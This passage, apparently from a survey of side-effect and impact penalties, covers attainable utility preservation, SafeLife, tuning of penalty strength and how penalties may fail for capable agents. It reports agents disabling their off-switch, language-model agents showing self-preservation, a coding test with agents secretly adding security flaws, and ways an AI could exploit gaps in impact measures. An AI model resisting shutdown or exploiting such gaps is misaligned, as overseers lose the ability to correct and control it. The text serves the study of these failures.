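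In the room with two vases, the designer might choose one goal per vase, to keep it whole, worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not. The penalty is then 0.5 for breaking one vase and 1 for breaking both. With ten vases and ten such goals, each broken vase adds 0.1, including the last. The designer can also leave the dead leaf out of the goals. These improvements depend on choosing good goals, which again requires some knowledge of what people care about.

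Unreachability and relative reachability are also comparisons of value, since reachability is just the value of a goal that pays 1 on arrival at a certain state. All three measures fit the general form

d(s, b) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

where x runs over the goals, wₓ is the weight of each goal, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. Naiff and Goel put relative reachability and attainable utility in a single class for this reason, and unreachability is the case with only one goal.

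| Measure | Goals it compares | What counts | One vase broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Returning to the baseline state | Losses | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | Reaching each possible state | Losses | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Attainable utility | Any chosen set, here keeping each vase whole | Gains and losses | 0.5 | 1 |

Armstrong and Levinstein had already suggested a similar penalty for any large difference the AI makes to the expected value of a wide range of utility functions. Their penalty depends on how well the world is likely to turn out according to each function, whereas attainable utility depends on how well the agent could do if it tried.

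In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues argue that the goals used to measure attainable utility can even be random, because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine hinders production of everything it could have made. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers intended.

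In the 12-state room, suppose a goal gives each state a random score between 0 and 1, and an agent pursuing the goal would go to the highest-scoring state it could reach and stay there. Each state is equally likely to score highest, and the left vase is whole in half of them, so breaking that vase lowers the attainable score for about half of all random goals. With five random goals, the chance that breaking the vase lowers the attainable score for none of them is about 1 in 32.

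Purely random goals should give a much weaker signal in a large world than in a small one, at least for an agent patient enough to take a long walk to the best state. The best of n random scores is on average n/(n + 1). With two vases in the room, breaking one lowers the attainable score from 12/13 to 6/7, a loss of about 0.066, and breaking both lowers it to 3/4, a loss of about 0.173. With ten vases there are 3,072 states, and breaking one lowers the attainable score by only about 0.0003, because the agent can nearly always find another state that scores almost as well.

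### Keeping later tasks possible

A change in the agent's own abilities matters to people because they may need those abilities later. *Conservative Agency* treats reward design as a repeated game in which designers give the agent a reward function, see what goes wrong and correct it. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected task requires. Krakovna and colleagues argued similarly in 2020 that people may later want the agent to do a different task in the same place. An agent that has broken a vase, for example, can't put flowers in it.

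They turned this idea into a bonus for keeping later tasks possible:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and β is the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends. Before that, it is 1 − γ, the chance that the task stops at any given step. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all are equally likely.

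This version gave the agent a reason to take the customer's sushi, which adding a baseline is meant to remove. In a world without chance, the bonus then uses the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(b) instead of Vᵢ(s), so the agent gets no credit for preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. This bonus gives the agent the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty, because the two always add up to Vᵢ(b), which the agent can't influence. For example, if Vᵢ(b) is 0.9 and Vᵢ(s) is 0.6, the bonus counts 0.6 and the penalty counts the missing 0.3. If the only possible later task is to return to the starting state, the bonus rewards reversibility.

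The gridworld results followed the same pattern as in 2018. With the reversibility bonus, the agent pushed the box into the corner every time, just as it did with no bonus. With the future-task bonus, it never did. In another puzzle, the agent collected coins that lay behind boxes. Each coin disappeared when taken, so the task itself was irreversible. With two boxes, the reversibility agent left both stuck against walls, and the future-task agent left neither stuck. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a small neural network to estimate the bonus could handle the larger puzzle, but it still left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

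Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, gave this trade-off a firmer basis. They considered an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and will learn it later, and showed that such an agent does best by balancing its current reward against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. On this view, an impact penalty is a way to handle uncertainty about the task, and the right auxiliary goals are those the designers might turn out to want. Both test environments were again gridworlds.

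### Why gains count as well as losses

Relative reachability penalises only losses, which seems sensible because people don't mind an agent becoming better at what they want. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, also penalises gains, mainly to keep the agent from resisting shutdown.

An agent that has shut down can achieve nothing, so all its attainable utilities are 0. Suppose, as in the earlier off-switch example, that people are about to switch the agent off and that staying on would be worth 250. If the agent disables the switch, its attainable utility rises from 0 to 250. The penalty is 0 if the measure counts only losses, and 250 if it also counts gains.

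The penalty also works in the other direction, so if nobody was going to switch the agent off, shutting itself down would be a loss of 250. AUP therefore discourages the agent from changing whatever was going to happen. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes an agent that expects to stay on and then sees a person getting ready to switch it off. Because the comparison restarts at each step, shutdown is now the default, and the agent incurs a large penalty if it resists.

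The same reasoning applies to power, because money, computing capacity and general skills help with almost any goal, so acquiring them raises many attainable utilities at once. In Turner's account, an action can have an impact by using up resources that other goals would have needed, or by putting the agent in a better position to pursue goals in general. Making one paperclip does very little of either, while turning the planet into paperclips uses up nearly everything. Turner also argued that if the penalty covers every computable goal, the agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other. No real agent can calculate such a penalty, and the argument no longer holds for a short list of goals.

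In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used the inaction baseline to test whether agents would disable their off switch. Agents that counted only losses disabled it, while agents that also counted gains left it alone, whether they used relative reachability or attainable utility. This protection also depends on how the designer represents shutdown, since it did not carry over to another gridworld in which interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

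The incentive matters for current systems. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested 15 language-model agents and found self-preservation, meaning attempts to prevent, delay or reverse an unwelcome outcome, in 26% of episodes. The rate was highest, at 69%, when the agents had to give up access or computing power, a kind of loss that would lower almost every attainable utility.

Penalising gains also discourages improvements, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out. An agent that repairs a broken machine on its way through a factory makes many goals easier to achieve, and AUP penalises it much as if it had broken a working machine. If the repair is the task, the task reward has to outweigh the penalty.

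Another limitation is that AUP measures what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. *Be Considerate* (2021) pointed this out for both AUP and the future-task bonus. If an agent locks a storeroom and keeps the only key, it can still pursue every goal that involves the storeroom, but nobody else can. Turner had considered measuring what humanity could achieve, but chose the agent's own abilities as a simpler stand-in that he expected to produce better behaviour. The choice does help with shutdown, which changes the agent's abilities far more than anyone else's.

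### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without causing a specific side effect: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off-switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. Finishing the task earned 1 point, and a hidden score deducted 2 points for the side effect.

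They calculated the penalty with Q-values, comparing each action a with the no-op:

penalty(s, a) = λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The denominator is the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent learned the Q-values over 6,000 episodes and explored at random for the first 4,000.

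| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, with nine-step rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The model-free agent learns only from experience, without a model for looking ahead. Its results are averages over 50 trials. It failed the off-switch test because it compares outcomes only one step ahead. It left the switch alone only when the penalty strength λ was above 1, but at those values it would not finish any task that ends on reaching a goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode and brings every attainable utility to 0, so the penalty is exactly λ and the reward is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

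In the crate world, the agent needed only five random goals. Turner and colleagues had reasoned that if the values of different goals were unrelated, the agent would need an enormous number of random goals to find one that happened to protect the crate. The small number suggests that the values are strongly correlated, at least in a world with a few dozen states.

The relative reachability agent failed two tests because it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, so the table does not show that attainable utility is a better measure. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their baseline and with gains included. The main advantage they claimed for attainable utility was that it requires less computation. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is 144 values for the 12-state room and more than 9 million for the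 room with ten vases. AUP needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal.

### SafeLife

The next test, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), was much larger. Its environment is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce complicated patterns, and one change can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns in blue squares or removing red cells. Green patterns nearby do not affect the reward, but they are often fragile.

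The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs the green cells compared with a run in which it does nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley used an *earth-mover distance*, the least total movement that would turn one layout into the other. Moving a cell by one square counts as about 0.2, moving it by five squares as about 0.76, and destroying it as 1. Like "twenty billion questions", the score compares descriptions, and it works because the designers know that the green cells are what matters. They kept it out of training because an agent that had learned to protect green cells in particular could not be used to test whether agents avoid side effects in general.

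They also trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The penalty helped a little in levels where nothing moved on its own. In levels with *spawners*, which keep producing new cells at random, it made agents less safe around the changing patterns, because they destroyed the new growth to bring the level closer to its starting state.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied AUP to SafeLife, which has billions of states. That is too many for an agent to learn a goal that gives each state a random reward, so they used a single auxiliary goal instead. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. They then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, to reduce each picture to one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The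 agent trained for a million steps to maximise this reward, then for another 3.9 million on the actual task with the AUP penalty, without being told that green cells mattered.

The table compares the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and had no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% as many |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |
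| Building patterns, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% as many |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 111% as high | 39% as many |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because the agent with the simple starting-state penalty wandered about there and usually earned nothing. In the levels for removing red cells and in the more crowded building levels, the simple penalty prevented more side effects than AUP did, but its agent earned less. A theorem in the same paper helps to explain why the AUP agent could earn more. If the agent can get between two states in either direction within k steps, their values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, that limit is 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step and about 8.8 for one that takes ten. For a permanent change, the difference can be as large as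 33. The AUP agent could therefore push crates around with little penalty, while the simple penalty counted every displaced cell.

These results warrant caution. The researchers evaluated the agents on their training levels, eight at a time. The results also varied considerably, and in a second set of runs on the easy building levels, AUP with the same settings had just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent, rather than 28%. When the agent met a new level in every episode, side effects generally rose, though they stayed below those of an unpenalised agent with the same training.

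In SafeLife, using four or eight auxiliary goals made the agent perform worse, whereas in the gridworlds more goals had reduced side effects. The researchers had not expected this and could not fully explain it. They also suspected that the penalty was helping the agent learn its task, since the penalized agent sometimes earned more reward than one trained only on the task reward. If so, some of the reduction in side effects may come from better learning rather than from preserving attainable utility. The SafeLife results show that a penalty not designed around green cells can protect many of them, but they are weaker evidence for the theory of why this works.

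### Tests since SafeLife

These experiments are six or more years old, and their agents were small programs that learned one kind of game. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* later adapted the AUP penalty to larger systems, namely language-model agents that edit software or play text-based games. It keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models. An action incurs a large penalty if the overseers score it very differently from a cautious default.

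Using an overseer's score avoids the hardest part of AUP, since nobody knows how to calculate what a language-model agent could achieve if it pursued some random goal as well as possible. But the score is a judgement about an action and may have nothing to do with the agent's future abilities. The experiments therefore support penalising deviations from a default, but do not show whether attainable utility is a good measure of impact for language-model agents.

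*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents when evaluating the agents, for example by letting them act on simulated tools and checking for risky actions. Some systems also put a guard outside the model, which may block a tool call if the action would be hard to reverse. Such a guard uses the idea behind unreachability, but it can allow ordinary irreversible actions only if someone has decided which ones the task needs.

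## How strong the penalty should be

Even with a good baseline and deviation measure, the designer has to choose the penalty strength λ. If λ is too low, the agent accepts a huge impact for a slightly better result, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. The table gives an invented example with four plans. Utility is how well a plan does the task according to the agent's proxy reward, and the score is utility minus λ times impact.

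| Plan | Utility | Impact | Score at λ = 6 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 5 | 1 | −1 | **3** | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| Fast | 7 | 3 | −11 | 1 | **5.5** | 6.85 |
| Catastrophic | 10 | 40 | −230 | −70 | −10 | **8** |

The agent does nothing when λ is above 5, chooses the careful plan when λ is between 1 and 5, the fast plan when it is between about 0.08 and 1, and the catastrophic plan when it is lower still. Each threshold is the next plan's extra utility divided by its extra impact. The fast plan has 2 more utility and 2 more impact than the careful one, so the agent prefers it to the careful plan once λ is below 1. The catastrophic plan has 3 more utility and 37 more impact than the fast one, so the agent chooses it only when λ is below 3/37.

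These thresholds depend on the units of utility. If the designer multiplied every utility by 100, the thresholds would rise to 500, 100 and about 8, and a λ of 2 would produce the catastrophe instead of the careful plan. Turner and colleagues proved that, for attainable utility preservation (AUP), a designer who multiplies the reward by a constant must multiply λ by the same constant to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged. They also suggested that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward function might be, but there is no obvious way to turn that doubt into a number.

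### Lowering λ step by step

A designer could start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) works out when this is safe. With the four plans, if the designer starts at 6 and lowers λ slowly, the agent does nothing until λ drops below 5. It then chooses the careful plan, and the designer can stop.

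Armstrong and Levinstein had already doubted that this procedure was safe. A designer might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe range entirely. Lindner and colleagues noted that this can happen with any fixed step size. For example, if a designer starts λ at 100 and subtracts 10 each time, the agent still does nothing at 10 and chooses the catastrophe at 0. Halving λ works better here, because λ goes from 6.25 to 3.125, where the agent chooses the careful plan. The safe range, from 5 down to 0.08, spans a factor of about 62, so a designer who divides λ by less than that at each step can't skip it.

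In practice the designer doesn't know the thresholds, but TurnTrout showed that a few estimates can be enough. Suppose the designer knows only that utility runs from 0 to 10, every catastrophe has an impact of at least 40, and some harmless plan has a utility of 7 and an impact of at most 3. Any harmless plan with a utility above 5 would be satisfactory.

- While λ is above 10/40, or 0.25, no catastrophe can beat doing nothing, because the penalty exceeds the greatest possible utility.
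- Once λ is below 2/3, the plan with utility 7 loses less than 2 to the penalty and scores more than 5, so no plan with a utility of 5 or less can win.

If λ is between 0.25 and 0.67, the winning plan must be satisfactory, so the designer could set λ to 0.5 on the first try. In TurnTrout's own example, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and reasonable plans differ in utility by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest λ that guarantees a satisfactory plan is then three times the lowest.

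The AUP gridworlds provide some evidence that the procedure works. In the world with the crate, the agent caused side effects when λ was small but reached the goal without them at the default of 0.67. Above λ = 1, however, the agent never finished any task that ended at a goal square, because ending the episode carries a penalty of λ and reaching the goal gives a reward of only 1.

This limit comes from the way the gridworld represents the end of a task, not from the crate, since an agent that took the safe route would incur the same penalty of λ for finishing. The model-free version needed a λ above 1 to leave its off-switch alone, so no single λ let it pass all five tests. Turner and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a designer can seemingly lower λ until the agent is effective.

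### When lowering λ is not safe

TurnTrout's argument works only if utility has a limit. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and TurnTrout replied that utility in this setting lies between 0 and 1. The limit matters even for much smaller utilities. If the catastrophic plan had a utility of 10,000 instead of 10, it would beat doing nothing as soon as λ fell below 250. The careful plan beats doing nothing only when λ is below 5, so as λ was lowered, the agent would switch directly from doing nothing to the catastrophic plan.

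The starting value of λ has to be safe too. Even if the safe range is wide, the designer may not know where it begins, so TurnTrout warned against starting at λ = 1 just because it seems natural. If utility is at most 1, then 1/λ is the largest impact that any plan could justify. TurnTrout suggested first setting 1/λ to the impact of making one paperclip, then raising it by the same amount at each step.

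The most important assumption is that catastrophes have a much larger measured impact than useful plans. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted this, because anything a powerful AI did might become news and affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. Suppose this publicity adds 100 to the impact of every plan except doing nothing. The careful plan would then beat doing nothing only when λ is below 0.050, the fast plan only below 0.068, and the catastrophic plan only below 0.071. At any λ, the agent would either do nothing or cause the catastrophe.

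If a penalty measures the wrong thing, there may be no strength at which the AI is both useful and safe. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for each tonne of waste, whether the waste is toxic or harmless. If a reaction with toxic waste makes as much product as a harmless one but produces less waste, the AI prefers the toxic one at every positive λ. It shuts the plant down if λ is high enough, and releases toxic waste if λ is lower.

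A value of λ that works can also fail when the agent's options change. At λ = 0.2, the fast plan scores 6.4 and the catastrophic plan scores 2. If a locked door or a broken tool rules out both useful plans, the agent will choose the catastrophic plan, because doing nothing scores 0. Above λ = 0.25, it would do nothing instead. Lowering λ only until the agent is useful therefore gives more protection against this failure than lowering it until the agent is fast.

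### A penalty or an impact budget

An *impact budget* is a fixed limit, B, on a plan's impact. The agent chooses the plan with the highest utility within that limit. With the four plans, the agent does nothing if B is below 1, chooses the careful plan if B is at least 1 but below 3, the fast plan if B is at least 3 but below 40, and the catastrophic plan if B is 40 or more. A budget of 10 would exclude the catastrophic plan even if its utility were 10,000, which is why Hobson preferred a limit.

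However, a budget gives the agent no reason to avoid impact below the limit. With a budget of 39, the agent would choose a plan with a utility of 7.01 and an impact of 39 over the fast plan, which has a utility of 7 and an impact of 3. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, the wasteful plan would score about −12.5 and the fast plan 5.5. TurnTrout preferred the penalty partly because it accounts for the diminishing returns of extra impact, and partly because it tends to leave a wider margin between settings that produce useful plans and settings that produce catastrophes. In the four-plan example, the budget has to grow by a factor of 40 for the agent to move from the careful plan to the catastrophe, while λ has to shrink by a factor of 62.

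TurnTrout also proved that any plan that wins at some λ wins at some budget too, and that the plans appear in the same order. But a plan can win at some budget without winning at any λ. For example, a plan with a utility of 5.5 and an impact of 2.5 would win with a budget of 2.5, but at every λ either the careful or the fast plan scores higher.

The two methods can also work together. A budget of 10 with λ = 0.5 would exclude the catastrophe no matter how high its utility, and would still discourage waste. Both methods would depend on the same impact measure, so combining them would not help if the measure underestimated the catastrophe.

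Lindner and colleagues pointed out that a penalty corresponds to an implied limit, but the λ that matches a particular limit can be hard to find. In *Safety as a Budget* (2026), researchers trained vision-language models, which process images and text, with a ceiling on harm, and the training procedure adjusted λ automatically. With a ceiling of 10%, λ rose to 2.0 and later settled at about 1.4. The researchers needed this run to discover which fixed λ would work. Fixing λ at 2 produced 8.1% harm on new examples, statistically indistinguishable from the run with the ceiling. Fixing it at 1.42, close to where the first run had settled, produced 12.0% harm, no lower than training without a ceiling.

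This ceiling applied to the rate of harm across many answers, whereas an impact budget limits a single plan. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that spend resources. A cost penalty sets one trade-off between success and spending but does not directly control how often the agent overspends, so the method adds a separate limit on the probability of overspending.

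A designer could avoid the trade-off by ranking the objectives. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks five objectives in strict priority order, with low impact ahead of the task reward. Among the four plans, a strict order that puts low impact first would always select doing nothing, since every useful plan has some impact. An agent could do useful work under such an order only if a useful plan could tie with inaction on the impact measure.

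### Adjusting λ after each mistake

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati proposed adjusting λ while the agent works, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026). In place of AUP's attainable utilities, the penalty adds up how far several evaluators' scores for an option differ from their scores for a cautious default. The agent takes the option with the highest utility, by its own estimate, minus λ times that penalty. The system then observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong, and updates λ:

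new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

Here η is the step size and α is the target rate of loss. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a clean action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean actions therefore cancel one full loss, which matches the target rate of 5%.

Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss stays close to the target under these conditions:

- The default action never causes a loss.
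- Every other option has a penalty above 0.
- The numbers of possible states and actions are finite.
- The system observes the exact loss after each action.

Under these conditions there is some level L at which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, so the agent always takes the default. In the four-plan example, L is 5. If λ starts at λ₀, which may be at most L + η, then after n actions

average loss ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

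The proof treats λ as a running total. After n actions, λ has changed by η times the difference between the total loss and αn. Losses stop once λ reaches L, so λ can never rise above L + η, which limits the total loss. The result does not depend on probabilities and holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If the system learns of each loss up to D actions late, the bound allows up to D further losses.

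The condition on penalties is demanding. If all the evaluators give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the default, its penalty is 0 and no λ can discourage it. Small errors in the evaluators' scores also matter, because Overman and Bayati showed that errors can reduce the penalty by up to twice their total size. In the four-plan example, where only the catastrophe causes a loss, any λ of at least 10/40 = 0.25 is safe if the scores have no errors. With a total error of 15, the penalty for the catastrophe could fall from 40 to 10, and λ would have to be at least 1.

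They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games don't let the player do nothing, so the default was the option with the fewest ethical violations. Each run lasted 100 actions, with λ starting at 0, and the table shows averages over ten runs.

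| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

All six results were within about three percentage points of their targets. The 15% target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, while the 10% target reduced it by about a quarter in *Pendragon Rising*. Results in both games slightly exceeded the strictest target, probably because λ started at 0 and 100 actions were too few to make up for the early violations. Rates were also close to the targets in a coding test, in which weaker models reviewed patches from an agent that sometimes had secret instructions to add security flaws.

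The guarantee may not strictly cover the MACHIAVELLI runs. The loss for each choice was the number of violations beyond the minimum available, so three extra violations would give a loss of 3, but the theorem requires a loss of at most 1. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the system controlled the rate of violations that this copy detected.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed λ in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The two agents harmed animals on about the same share of steps, 22.9% with the adjustable λ and 22.5% with the fixed one. The agent with the adjustable λ earned more reward, 70 compared with 62. In one winter example, the agent with the fixed λ waited for 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 squares, while the agent with the adjustable λ visited 36.

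The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many. In two 70-step examples, one in summer and one in winter, the agent with the adjustable λ did 116 units of harm in total and the other agent did 107. Two examples are weak evidence, but they show that controlling the rate of violations does not necessarily reduce the amount of harm.

### What an average rate allows

A target of 1% over 10,000 actions permits about 100 violations. The bound also allows extra losses while λ adjusts, up to 51 if L = 5, η = 0.1 and λ starts at 0. It doesn't limit how serious each violation is, except by requiring that no loss counts for more than 1.

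A run can satisfy the guarantee and still end in disaster. Suppose the agent faces the same four plans each time, only the catastrophe causes a loss, λ starts at 5, η is 0.1 and the target is 10%. Each action without a loss lowers λ by 0.01, and the agent moves from the careful plan to the fast one. After 492 actions without a loss, λ has reached 0.08, and the agent chooses the catastrophe. The average loss is one in 493, or about 0.2%, far below the target. The system then raises λ by 0.09, an increase that would have prevented the catastrophe if the system had made it one action earlier.

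TurnTrout's designer stops lowering λ once the agent is useful, but this rule keeps lowering it after every clean action. A designer could add a minimum value for λ. The bound would still hold, because a minimum can only raise λ. In the example, a minimum of 0.25 would prevent the catastrophe. But to choose that minimum, the designer would need to know how large a catastrophe's impact is compared with the utility it offers, which is the same kind of estimate that TurnTrout's argument requires.

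A stricter target does not solve the problem either. The theorem can rule out even one full loss in n actions only if its bound on total loss, αn + (L − λ₀)/η + 1, is below 1. This requires λ to start above L and stay there for all n actions, and an agent with such a λ always takes the default.

The guarantee also depends on the system detecting the losses. Random errors in the observations mostly cancel out over time, but systematic ones do not. If the system detects only half of the violations, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 2%. If it can't detect some kind of harm at all, it counts each instance as an action without a violation and lowers λ.

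*Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a related method, limits how far a new policy may depart from one known to be safe, and its guarantee also controls risk on average. According to the paper, this guarantee helps in deciding whether to deploy a policy across many cases, but is less informative about whether a particular action is safe. Overman and Bayati likewise say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

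## Whether the penalty holds for a highly capable agent

Every method of choosing λ assumes that the impact measure gives catastrophes a much higher number than useful plans. The gridworld agents could do little to violate that assumption, since they mostly moved around and pushed crates. An agent that understands physics, writes software and builds machines has far more plans to choose from, and the assumption fails if even one catastrophic plan gets a low number.

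A rough calculation shows that an agent is more likely to find a plan that defeats the penalty when it can think of more plans. In the four-plan example, an agent with λ = 2 chooses the careful plan, which scores 3. A catastrophic plan with a utility of 10 beats it only if its measured impact is below 3.5, so the measure would have to underestimate its true impact of 40 by more than 91%. Suppose each such plan has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being mismeasured that badly. An agent that can think of ten of these plans has about a 1% chance of finding a mismeasured one. The chance rises to about 63% with a thousand plans and nearly 100% with ten thousand. The agent would choose the mismeasured plan because it would have the highest score. Yudkowsky similarly argued that the more a perfect measure would hold an AI back, the more the AI gains from a gap in an imperfect one.

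The debate about such agents rests almost entirely on arguments and small constructed examples.

### When every action has the same impact

In a chaotic world, every action eventually changes almost everything. A measure that counts all changes therefore *saturates*, giving nearly every action the same large number. The table shows the four-plan example again, with an impact of 4 for every plan except doing nothing.

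| Plan | Utility | Impact | Score at λ = 6 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 5 | 4 | −19 | −3 | 3 |
| Fast | 7 | 4 | −17 | −1 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 10 | 4 | −14 | **2** | **8** |

The penalty is the same for all three active plans, so the catastrophic plan always scores 3 more than the fast one and 5 more than the careful one. The agent does nothing if λ is above 2.5 and causes the catastrophe if λ is lower, so no value of λ makes it choose a useful safe plan. An impact budget has the same problem, because a budget below 4 excludes all three plans and any larger budget allows them all. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI whose every movement already disturbs the weather as much as possible incurs no extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose.

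A ceiling on the measure is harmless if ordinary actions stay well below it. Suppose the measure is accurate up to 4 and gives 4 for anything larger. The careful plan still has an impact of 1 and the fast plan 3, and the agent chooses the careful plan whenever λ is between about 1.7 and 5.

The usual way to keep ordinary actions from counting as large changes is to describe the world with a list of coarse variables and count only foreseeable effects on them. Suppose one variable is whether a storm hits a certain city in a given week, which has a probability of 1%. An AI that makes someone's breakfast may affect whether the storm forms, but it can't tell in which direction, so its estimate stays at 1%. If it deliberately steers a storm to the city, the estimate rises to nearly 100%. The rule separates the two cases, but Armstrong and Levinstein noted that it works more easily when the AI is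 bad at predicting. A much better forecaster would know which storms each breakfast causes and which it prevents. If the list included enough such variables, every breakfast would count as a large change again.

Yudkowsky also worried that the rule might permit an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose a poison kills one in a thousand of a city's million inhabitants at random. Each person's risk of death rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the expected number of deaths rises by 1,000. A measure that checks people individually may miss this unless it also includes the total, so the designer has to know which totals matter.

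Krakovna said on AXRP that an agent can pursue its aims through such butterfly effects if they carry no penalty, but that penalising them creates other strange incentives. She suggested that an agent whose behaviour people can understand might avoid them, because it would be hard to explain giving someone apricots in order to swing an election. She also wanted the description of the world to be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about, perhaps using concepts that a household robot learns while doing its chores.

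Armstrong and Levinstein also proposed measuring impact by how easy the AI's existence is to detect. If no trace remains of someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. A perfect reasoner with all the evidence might always detect an AI, so they asked how large a random sample of the future it would need before it judged one hypothesis, that the AI existed or that it didn't, ten times as likely as the other. An AI that rebuilt the planet would show up in a tiny sample, while an AI that filtered some spam might show up only in a nearly complete one. The measure can therefore separate large impacts from small ones even though every action leaves some trace. But the paper's formula uses the sample size as the penalty, which would penalise the spam filter more, so a designer would have to reverse it. The measure also can't be computed exactly,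 because the AI has to estimate what a much better reasoner would conclude.

### When the agent understands the world differently

An impact measure is defined in terms of things in the agent's model of the world, and a capable agent may replace that model. Suppose designers measure how far the agent displaces atoms. If the agent later describes the world in terms of quarks or fields, with no atoms as such, the measured displacement may be 0 for every plan. In the four-plan example, the agent would then choose the catastrophe whatever the value of λ.

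The change can also work in the opposite direction. The penalty may work in training because a weak system sees only a few consequences of each action. When the system later learns that every action affects everything, the measure saturates and gives every action the same impact. At λ = 2, an agent that chose the careful plan before the change will then do nothing if that shared impact is above 5, and cause the catastrophe if it is below 5. Yudkowsky considered this especially dangerous because the AI might gain the new understanding only after it had become too intelligent for people to shut down.

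One possible remedy is a general notion of distance that applies to any model, whether it contains atoms, quarks or chess pieces. Nobody has written one down, and Yudkowsky thought the requirement was already far from simple. Attainable utility seems less sensitive to changes in the agent's model, because designers can define the auxiliary goals in terms of what the agent observes. A camera has the same pixels whatever the agent believes about physics. But the agent still has to use its model to estimate how well it could pursue each goal. Krakovna's learned concepts have a similar weakness, since they may change as the agent learns more.

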